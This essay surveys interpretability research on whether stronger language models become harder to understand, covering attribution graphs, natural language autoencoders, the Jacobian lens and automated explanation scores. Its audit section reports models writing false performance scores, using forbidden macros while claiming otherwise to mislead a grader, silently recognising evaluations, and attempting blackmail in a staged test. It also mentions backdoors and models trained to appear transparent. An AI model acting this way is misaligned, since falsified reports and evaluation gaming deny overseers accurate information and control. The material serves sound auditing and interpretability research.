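According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations worked together to replicate and extend the work on attribution graphs. Because the tools are available for open models, outsiders can check the method on those models, which they cannot do on Claude's private activations.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares open models on the line-length task and reports that how well a model predicts line breaks depends on its architecture and training data as well as its size. The paper measures performance on the task, so it doesn't establish whether the circuits become easier or harder to understand with size. But its findings suggest that a difference between a large and a small model may not be an effect of strength when their architecture or training data also differ.

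The study found SAE features that activate most strongly at particular positions in a line, much like those in Claude. Automatic explanations of these features often missed their role in counting, as *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports. Someone relying on those explanations might have dismissed the features as incoherent. The explanation scores that researchers use to compare dictionaries could therefore underestimate how much of a circuit people can understand.

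### What the circuits imply for the peak

The strongest evidence that models are still approaching the peak comes from cases where the same kind of circuit becomes more general or precise in a larger model, as with sharing across languages and the features for addition. Haiku also uses one addition feature in both sums and citations, which is evidence against placing all of its arithmetic in the valley. However, the models compared are much weaker than the 2026 frontier, and Haiku's better features came with a larger reconstruction error.

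An unfamiliar circuit is weak evidence that a model has passed the peak. Haiku adds two-digit numbers in an unfamiliar way, but people can do the same sums and understand every step of its method. The method reflects the limits of the architecture and how the model learned, not a superhuman grasp of arithmetic. To support the view that frontier models are past the peak, researchers would have to trace a task on which a model clearly outperforms people and find a necessary step that experts cannot translate into concepts they already have. Lindsey and colleagues mostly traced tasks that an educated person can do or check, so they were unlikely to find such a step.

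Haiku's circuits vary in how easy they are to read, which fits the view that there is no single peak. Its steps from Dallas to Austin are easy to follow, but the tracing method hides how it chooses the correct year, and its line-breaking circuit becomes clearer when researchers describe it as geometry. The model's general strength is the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain these differences. There could still be a trend across models, since circuits could all become easier or harder to read in stronger models while the differences between tasks remained.

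For an auditor, the parts of the computation that a traced circuit leaves out matter more than whether the visible parts seem human. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a failure to find problems using their current methods should be only modestly reassuring, because those methods could easily miss the computation that matters. They also expect the mechanisms of more capable models to become harder to guess in advance. That would make tools that reveal unexpected steps more valuable, even if people could understand each step once they found it.

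## What can be read in words from Claude models of 2025 and 2026

Reading one attribution graph can take hours, and the best-studied circuits come from a small model released in 2024. Anthropic has since published two methods for describing a model's internal states in words and has applied them to Claude models up to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These models are among the most capable whose internals researchers have described in any detail. A tool that can only produce words will produce them for any model, so readable output alone does not show that these models have not passed the interpretability peak. That conclusion also depends on how much of the model the words capture and what that part of the model does.

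### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The verbalizer receives one activation from the subject model, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description. Both start as copies of the subject model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

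If h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

over activations from a large body of text. The reconstructor learns by adjusting its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so if one description leads to an error of 0.3 and another to 0.5, training makes the first kind more likely.

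This formula does not require readable text, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during later training. The readable style therefore comes partly from this preparation and is not itself a finding about the subject model.

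After the preparation, the NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Full training raised this to 60–80%. To test whether the increase came from a private code between the two models hidden in the wording, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Variance explained fell only slightly each time, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

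This is good evidence that human language can convey much of what the activations contain, but it doesn't show that people understand 60–80% of the model. The reconstructor is built from the subject model, so it already processes text in much the same way. If a description identifies a passage as a Korean court chronicle, the reconstructor can recreate much of the activity that any such passage produces in its layers, including patterns that nobody has explained.

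### NLAs for three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the same training data for each and took activations from two-thirds of the way through each model. The NLAs explained a similar share of the variance for the two Haiku models and a smaller share for Opus 4.6 throughout training.

The researchers also ran five tests of whether the descriptions contained information that an activation should hold, such as a user's occupation when the text implies it. Scores improved during training for all three models, and the Opus descriptions did best on four of the five tests. Some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the Opus NLA rose only from 83% to 86%, so most of its accuracy came from the preparation before training.

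The lower variance explained for Opus is weak evidence that models become harder to read as they get stronger, and its better descriptions are weak evidence that they become easier to read. Opus may hold more information than fits into 500 tokens. Its verbalizer is also a copy of Opus and may be better at writing descriptions, the same problem that made the scores for larger Gemma models hard to interpret. The training budgets differed too, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of model sizes.

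### Planned rhymes and unexpected Russian

If a description is accurate, changing it should produce a predictable change in the model. The researchers tested this on Opus 4.6 with the carrot couplet that had earlier revealed planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation.

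When the change was strong enough, Opus stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier work had located the plan, but not in Opus. Opus, the much stronger model, therefore seems to plan rhymes in a way that people can recognise, but the NLA captures only part of the plan.

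In a second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and nobody had explained why. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. These descriptions appeared before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Four other conversations showed the same pattern with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

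The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The behaviour was strange, but the concept behind it, a user's real native language, was familiar, which shows that a strange fault can have an ordinary explanation inside the model.

### Invented details

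NLAs also make false claims. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but the quality of the writing declined.

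People can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about what the model is considering. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. If an activation held a concept unfamiliar to humans, the verbalizer might describe it with the nearest familiar idea, and the description would look just like an accurate one. A poor reconstruction might reveal the substitution, but the researchers found that reconstruction error is only a weak check on individual claims.

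### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens doesn't need a second model to write descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find the directions in a model's activations that dispose the model to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculated the matrix

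J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first vector alters the second. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts.

To read an activation h from layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

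lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token. Norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest numbers are the readout.

Averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from effects that depend on the context. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three contexts. The average is 2, so the lens links that direction to "spider". If a push along another direction changes the score by 3, −3 and 0, the average is 0 and the lens does not link that direction to the word, even though it affects the score in two of the contexts.

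The J-space is the set of points reachable by adding a few of these word directions with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allowed up to 25 directions, because about 25 were active at a time in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main subject. Together, these directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

That is far below the 60–80% for NLAs, but the two figures measure different things. An NLA can describe grammar, genre or position in a document, and its reconstructor can fill in much of what usually accompanies them, whereas the lens can only add up directions for single tokens.

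Twenty-five active directions do not mean 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readouts contained only about six of them at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that the contents may be best understood as a single state of mind.

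In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing that could be put into words or whether the lens fails there. In the last few layers, the readout mainly shows the next token. The interesting readouts come from the layers in between. For example, "spider" appears there while the model works out how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

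### What the J-space does in Sonnet 4.5

Swapping two words shows that the word directions affect the answer, but other parts of the activation might matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues estimated the model's representation of a concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. In another, it answered questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to match another concept when each part was swapped for that concept's corresponding part.

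| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Questions with an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| Single word directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Naming counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, while the questions required it to be the most likely answer. The part of the representation inside the J-space had most of the effect, although it contained only about 6–7% of the variance in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second. The last row shows that even the remainder worked mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

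The model can also hold the same information outside the J-space and use it there for different tasks. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, number words for the length of a line appeared in the J-space when the model had to report the length, but not when it only had to break the line in the right place.

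The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at each position, except for words the model was about to say. This barely affected the model's ability to judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions or find an answer in a passage. Performance on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero at the strongest setting. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold intermediate results internally.

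Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that Claude's internals have organised themselves in a way that is "reminiscent of our own minds". It lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. However, in the full results, trivia questions without answer options were among the tasks that suffered badly without it. Some tasks need the J-space and others don't, but Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a new task will need it.

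### Comparisons across model sizes

The study tested Claude models on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. Replacing the word direction for the intermediate concept with another concept's produced the new answer 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When the researchers asked models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, the requested concept tended to appear in the readout more often in larger models.

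These results fit the rising slope or the top of the curve better than a steep decline, because the stronger models' reasoning was at least as easy to redirect with words. But they are weak evidence of a trend. The gap between Haiku and the other two models is eight answers out of 50, which could be chance, and Opus did no better than Sonnet. A larger model might also be better at following an instruction to think about citrus fruit without having clearer concepts.

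### Nanda's assessment and the Qwen replication

Nanda contributed to the external commentary and tested the method on a model from another company. He was persuaded that models have what he called a "cognitive space", where they store intermediate results for other parts of the network to use. He expected such a space because a model that reasons in several steps has to keep the results somewhere, and it is efficient for many circuits to share one direction for each concept.

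Nanda was less convinced by the details of how the J-space is organised, which might not hold in other models. He regarded the lens as a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives, and thought it better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. He also noted that the lens finds the variables a model stores but not the algorithm that computes them.

He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model weaker than the Claude models in the original study. They used 25 short prompts instead of 1,000. The table summarises their results.

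| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a requested concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Distinct groups of layers | Visible, but less clear than in Claude |
| Facts with an unstated step | Swapping the final answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Not replicated |
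| Intermediate results in arithmetic | Not replicated |

The result for facts could have a simpler explanation. A model might reach "Paris" from a clue about champagne by combining a general direction for French things with one for capital cities, without first working out "France". Changing "France" would then change the answer only because its direction resembles the one for "Paris". Evidence from Sonnet 4.5 counts against this explanation, since swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. Nanda suspected that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy for this test. He thought experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities might explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic.

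Qwen's intermediate steps are harder to read than those of the stronger Claude models. If Qwen's weaker abilities are the cause, this is what one would expect before the interpretability peak. But the models differ in training and vocabulary too, and the team had not refined its test questions much, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### Whether tools that output words can find anything else

The main objection to using these results as evidence about the peak is that the tools select for concepts that can be put into words. The Jacobian lens defines each direction by the token it promotes. The verbalizer can only write sentences, and it learned its style from summaries in ordinary English. An alien abstraction has no word, so these tools would tend to miss it. If one model used 20 named concepts and another used the same 20 plus 200 without names, the lens could give equally readable lists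 for both.

The vocabulary affects what the lens finds. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda's team found that phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readouts for puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When they steered the model away from these phrases, it recognised puns and poems less often. They suspect that models with mostly English vocabularies have a similar representation, which the lens can't show because no single English token expresses it. A lens restricted to English tokens would have left this concept among the unreadable parts, even though it is easy to understand once found.

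The best reply to the objection is that Sonnet 4.5 needs its readable concepts, the ones with names, for at least some of its reasoning. When researchers removed them, the model lost almost all its ability to answer questions with an unstated step. If it relied mainly on nameless concepts for flexible reasoning, most of that reasoning should have survived. The part outside the J-space had most of the variance, but it had little influence on the answers once the researchers held the J-space fixed.

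The content outside the J-space also looks mundane so far. Gurnee and colleagues compared the word directions with SAE features and found that most features had little in common with them. The features outside the J-space mainly tracked syntax and other low-level details. This weakens the suggestion that the other 90% of the variance is full of advanced alien concepts. However, SAEs also miss some of what a model represents, and someone has to recognise what a feature does before classing it as low-level.

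The reply is also limited by the tasks behind it. To swap an intermediate concept, the researchers had to know in advance what it was, so they could only use questions whose hidden step had a name they knew. The broader tests, such as translation and summarisation, did not have this restriction, but they cover things that educated people can do, so they don't show what a model uses when it solves a mathematics problem that has defeated specialists.

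In an example closer to expert ability, Sonnet 4.5 was given the raw amino-acid sequence of a protein, and its readout contained ordinary scientific words for the protein's biological function. Few people could identify a protein by reading its sequence. The readout did not show how the model got from the sequence to the function. It may have remembered a well-known protein, or it may have used patterns that biologists would find unfamiliar. A model past the peak in some domain could likewise have readable conclusions that it reached in ways people can't read.

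Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret some readouts, even in the middle layers. They could not tell whether these were noise, concepts that need more than one token, or real content that they failed to recognise. They also found signs that the word directions do not quite match the ones the model uses. In some layers, the next block of neurons amplified certain SAE features more strongly than it amplified the word directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern that a model may be unable to express some information. For example, it might be unable to describe the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training, even though other methods can detect it.

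The evidence therefore counts against the strongest version of the view that frontier models are past the peak, which holds that their reasoning in general now relies mainly on alien concepts. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that such concepts have appeared in the few domains where models outperform experts. These tools can't provide strong evidence against that claim until researchers use them in one of those domains and account for what the words leave out.

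### Audits of newer models

Anthropic has also used these tools to audit models before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports such tests, describes an auditor giving the model fabricated search results, which the model ignored without saying why. The Jacobian lens later showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at that point, which suggests that the model had interpreted the results as an attack. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it wrote the false values.

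Claude Mythos Preview is the most capable model with a published example in either paper. Its developers had told it to complete a task without macros, small reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line claiming that it had not. Its written output did not explain the line, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. The motive is easy to understand, as it is in the two Opus cases. Researchers chose all three cases because the readings made sense, so they don't show how often the tools fail on these models.

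Anthropic's more systematic tests measured whether models recognise when they are being evaluated. On 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, NLAs detected signs of this in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. In a staged blackmail scenario, removing word directions such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5 raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 trials. Nanda cautioned that this may partly work by stopping the model from writing those words in its reasoning. Even so, readable concepts seem to affect some of the behaviour that auditors care about most.

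NLAs take a lot of compute, which limits how much auditors can use them. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The lens takes much less compute. Nanda's team made one for an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors. It seemed to work reasonably well, although they did not check it closely.

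The evidence still comes from models older than those at the frontier. Most of the J-space experiments used Sonnet 4.5, which came out about a year before GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026. The newest model in the NLA experiments is Opus 4.6, which is about seven months older than GPT-6 Astra. Progress over those months was fastest in work where alien concepts seem most likely, so results from the older models are weak evidence about the newer ones.

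Nanda wanted to build a lens for auditing Google's Gemini models and expected it to be moderately useful. He was less sure about future models that might reason at length in vectors instead of written text. Enough training to reason this way could move their internal representations away from human language, which would make tools that depend on words less reliable even if the models were no more capable than today's.

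## Measurements that would locate the peak

Comparing a 2024 result with a 2026 one cannot show how a model's capability affects its interpretability, because the subject models, the tools for studying them and the language models that write the explanations all improved over those two years. A better dictionary or explainer can raise a score even if the newer subject model is harder to understand.

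The invented explanation scores below show how this can happen. Each row is a subject model, and each column is a language model that explains the subject model's features.

| Subject model | 2024 explainer | 2025 explainer | 2026 explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2024 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Medium, 2025 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Large, 2026 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With any one explainer, the score falls by 0.05 from each subject model to the next. But better explainers raise the score by 0.10 a year, so a laboratory that always used its latest explainer would publish scores of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Readers might conclude that models were becoming easier to understand.

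Using the same explainer for every subject model can mislead in the other direction. A weak explainer might fail on a large model's features because they concern topics it handles poorly, even though a specialist could name them immediately. A fall in its scores across subject models could then reflect the explainer's limits rather than the subject models' concepts.

### How automated scores work

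*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists three steps in producing an automated interpretability score: explanation, scoring and aggregation. One language model explains a feature from its example texts, and another uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in other texts. The researchers then combine the scores of many features into one figure.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach at OpenAI, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, they ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. A simulator, also GPT-4, then read the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. If a is the true activation, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages,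 the score is the correlation

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 8 and 2. The score is 28 / √(24 × 36), or about 0.95. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, so it measures how well the predictions match the pattern of the activations, regardless of scale.

A stricter method, ablation scoring, replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the subject model's output changes:

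score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

If the two changes are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is 0.6. This tests whether the explanation captures what the neuron contributes to the output, but it takes much more computing power, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation.

Later methods give the second language model easier tasks. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the explanation. EleutherAI, a research organisation, estimated that its pipeline could explain 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* adds intervention scoring, which rates explanations of the effects of changing a feature. This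 method could explain features that the others missed, such as those with a clear effect on the output but no obvious pattern in the input.

### Two trends that disagree

In 2023, Bills and colleagues found that explanation scores "plummet", in Atkinson and Feucht's words, as the subject model grows, and rise slowly with stronger explainers. This is close to the pattern in the invented table, but the models were far weaker than today's, so the result would at most show a descent into the valley of confused abstractions.

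It might not show even that. In its announcement, published under the same title, OpenAI suggested that the later layers, which are harder to explain, might be responsible. The method also explained single neurons, which are hard to interpret because of superposition. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, neurons scored 0.147 on average, while directions that the researchers had optimised for a high score averaged 0.718. Because of that optimisation, the result does not prove that the model uses those directions, but it shows how much the score depends on what researchers choose to explain.

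High scores also didn't guarantee good explanations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations of the same neurons. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal role in how the model handled the concepts they supposedly represented.

For SAE features, Heap and colleagues found the opposite trend. Scores rose with model size, even in networks with random weights. They used the same explainer, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, for every model. But each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, so larger models also had larger dictionaries. They suspected that the larger dictionaries made the features more specific and the scoring task easier. The gap between trained and random networks was also narrower in the larger models.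 Using the same explainer for every model is therefore not enough to produce a meaningful trend.

### Scores that depend on the pipeline

Research from 2026 shows how easily other details can affect the scores. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one detail at a time. They varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation:

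ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If features' average scores have a variance of 0.01, and each feature's score has a variance of 0.03 across draws, the ICC is 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor. When they changed only the random draw, simulation scores had an ICC of about zero for both models. Detection was the most stable method overall, but its ICCs across draws were only 0.18 and 0.07 for the two models. The ICC for fuzzing, the main method that Heap and colleagues used, was no higher than 0.35 under any of the four changes.

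For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the total variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. With most methods, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. An ICC can be low partly because the features are all about equally easy to explain, but picking out the best ones would still be unreliable.

A study of the interpretability curve would mostly compare averages, which are more stable. With the variances in the example, the average for 250 features would have a standard error of only about 0.013. The source of the texts is a bigger problem because it can shift many features' scores in the same direction. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four sources, so a difference of 0.1 between two models would mean little if researchers tested them on different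 text. Van der Ben and colleagues examined only one layer of each model and always used the same scorer, so their percentages may not apply to other layers or scorers.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different flaw, which let a rule outscore language models without reading the explanations. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia stored short passages, usually cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever that token is marked scored 0.979 on average across activating and non-activating passages, while the language models that read the explanations scored 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. Under a more cautious assumption about their positions, the rule still scored 0.880.

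The language models seldom followed the shortcut in the few passages where it gave the wrong answer, so they may not have used it. Chen also tested one scorer on passages cut at random positions, where the shortcut no longer works. Its ranking of the features stayed fairly similar, although its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331. Longer passages may have caused some of that fall. With the explanations shuffled among features, its score on the new passages was only 0.013, so the scorer was using the explanations.

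Such shortcuts could still create a false trend with model size. If larger models had features whose activity peaked more sharply, the middle token would be more informative for those models, and their scores could rise even if the explanations were no better. Chen recommends reporting, beside every result, the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, which would expose such a trend.

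Scores also depend on whether the test covers enough kinds of text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested explanations on Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The study selected features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a meaning. These features failed to respond to the Serbian translation up to four times as often as to an English rewording. They also failed to respond to the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as to the Latin one, although the words were identical. The first ratio may be too high because the selection favoured English and Russian, but a test in English alone would have missed the problem.

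### Hubinger's amplified overseer

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger called the fall after the peak "just an artifact of using a human overseer", which an amplified overseer might avoid. If he is right, a model's interpretability depends partly on the overseer. A mathematician with a strong AI assistant might understand a model that a mathematician could not understand alone. The model would then be past the peak only for the unaided mathematician, so anyone judging whether a model has passed the peak would have to specify the overseer.

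Automated scores already measure a kind of amplified overseer, because a language model writes the explanation and usually judges it too. These scores could stay high even when the explanations no longer help people. Bills and colleagues worried that explanations might predict a neuron's activity in ways people could not interpret, so they checked that people preferred the higher-scoring ones. But they were explaining GPT-2 XL, which probably has few concepts that take an expert to understand.

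Researchers could test Hubinger's claim by filling in the table of subject models and explainers with real measurements. If scores fell with model size for weak explainers but not for the strongest one, the fall would be due to the overseer. That result would cover only the explainer's own understanding, so researchers would also have to test whether people can use the explanations to predict what the subject model does. Suppose the strongest explainer predicts correctly 80% of the time for both a medium and a large model, while people who read its explanations manage 70% for the medium model and 50% for the large one. The large model would then be as interpretable as the medium one to the explainer, but less so to people who rely on its explanations.

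Experimenters should mix some false explanations in with the true ones and count how many people reject the false ones. Someone who accepts false explanations as readily as true ones is trusting the assistant instead of understanding the model. An auditor in that position would still need separate evidence that the assistant is honest and competent.

Hubinger also warns that a model given feedback from interpretability tools during training might learn only to look transparent. A model trained to do well on these measurements would therefore be a poor test of the curve.

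### A decisive study

The study would need one family of models that differ in size but have the same design and similar training data. Gemma Scope 2 already covers Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The same model can be on different sides of the peak in different tasks, so researchers should also measure how well people do on each task and use the same tasks for every model.

This would separate the effect of passing human ability from other effects of model size. In the invented results below, readability might be how often people correctly predict a model's response to an intervention.

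| Model | Task A: ability | Task A: readability | Task B: ability | Task B: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Below people | 0.50 | Below people | 0.40 |
| Medium | Equal to people | 0.70 | Below people | 0.50 |
| Large | Above people | 0.60 | Equal to people | 0.70 |
| Largest | Above people | 0.50 | Above people | 0.60 |

If readability peaked at a different model size for each of the two tasks, and each peak came where the model matches human performance on that task, that would be strong evidence for Olah's curve. If readability peaked at the medium model on both tasks, something else about that model would be a more likely cause. To be convincing, the pattern would have to hold across many tasks, and the researchers would need to define human level in advance.

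Matching dictionaries across models is hard. Giving every model the same number of features puts a large model with many concepts at a disadvantage, but scaling the dictionary with the model, as Heap and colleagues did, may make larger models look better than they are. The best solution is to train several dictionaries for each model and record how much compute it takes to reach a fixed standard. For example, the standard might be that the subject model, when running on the reconstructions, predicts text as well as a model trained with half the compute. Dividing the dictionary's compute by the subject model's training compute gives a ratio that researchers can compare across sizes. They should also report results when every model gets the same amount of dictionary compute, because an auditor may have the same amount available for each.

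Researchers should use the same explainer, scorer and texts for all the models, and repeat the measurement over several random draws. A second, much stronger explainer would test Hubinger's claim. Shuffled explanations, networks with random weights and rules that ignore the explanations would show how high a score can be without any understanding. Researchers should select features by their effect on the task, since a random sample could consist mostly of irrelevant features.

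Human raters would read an explanation or a traced circuit and predict how the model responds when researchers suppress or strengthen part of it. Predicting ordinary answers would be a poor test because raters who know the right answer can predict a competent model without understanding how it works. A control group would see examples of the model's behaviour but no explanation, and the difference between the groups would measure what the explanation adds. For tasks where the model outperforms most people, the raters should include leading specialists.

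The same interventions provide the causal checks. Even a sensible-looking explanation fails if suppressing a supposed intermediate concept doesn't change the answer as the explanation implies. Training each dictionary with several seeds would identify stable features, and researchers could then run the remaining tests for a truly alien feature on the stable features that have no label.

### What each position predicts

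The table shows what each position predicts as models in one family become stronger.

| Measurement | Not yet past the peak | Already past the peak | No single peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery cost, relative to training cost | Flat or falling on the rising slope | Rises most on tasks where the model exceeds people | Depends more on training data, design and layer |
| Unexplained share, with matched dictionaries | Falls as concepts become cleaner | Rises on tasks above human level | Varies between tasks and layers, with no shared turning point |
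| Stable but unlabelled features | Few, and experts can name most of them | More common above human level, and experts cannot name them | No consistent link with human level |
| Circuit success rate | Rises with strength | Falls above human level, where some steps have no familiar description | Depends on the kind of task at every size |
| Human prediction of behaviour | Improves with strength | Falls above human level, at least for people without AI help | Depends on the task and how the model was trained |

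The first column describes the rising slope. A model still in the valley could have features as hard to recover, and as large an unexplained share, as a model past the peak, so researchers would also have to examine the unexplained features. The muddled features of the valley might divide differently from seed to seed, whereas the alien features past the peak should be stable.

The effort needed to recover a model's concepts and the share of the model left unexplained are the weakest measurements for locating the peak, because a model with a much larger number of familiar concepts would also do badly on both. Testing how well people predict the model's behavior is more informative, but they may struggle with a long circuit even when every step is familiar. Researchers could check this by comparing circuits of similar length. If people still made more errors on tasks where the model outperforms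 them, complexity alone would be a less likely explanation.

To test the view that there is no single peak, the study would need to vary something other than model size. Training models of equal size on more and less varied text would test overfitting, one of the alternative explanations Olah listed under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*. If the variety of the text changed interpretability more than a tenfold increase in size did, a model's strength would be a poor guide to how interpretable it is.

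### What researchers can measure now

Researchers have done parts of this study, but with different models and methods. OpenAI compared dictionary error across models up to GPT-4 but did not test people's understanding of them. Anthropic's estimate of how often tracing succeeds covers only Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most careful tests of people's understanding used image classifiers.

Outside researchers could run most of the study on open models. Karne has already applied one method to three sizes of Gemma 3, using dictionaries of 16,384 features for each. At all three sizes, texts with the same meaning, even in different languages, shared far more active features than unrelated texts did. The result is encouraging for the method, but it does not show whether readability rises or falls with model size.

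At EleutherAI's rate for GPT-2, explaining the 262,000 features of one large Gemma dictionary would cost less than $250, although longer texts and better explainers would raise the price. Human raters would probably cost far more. Training new dictionaries is also expensive. He et al., who call the work highly resource-intensive, covered only part of their largest Qwen3 model.

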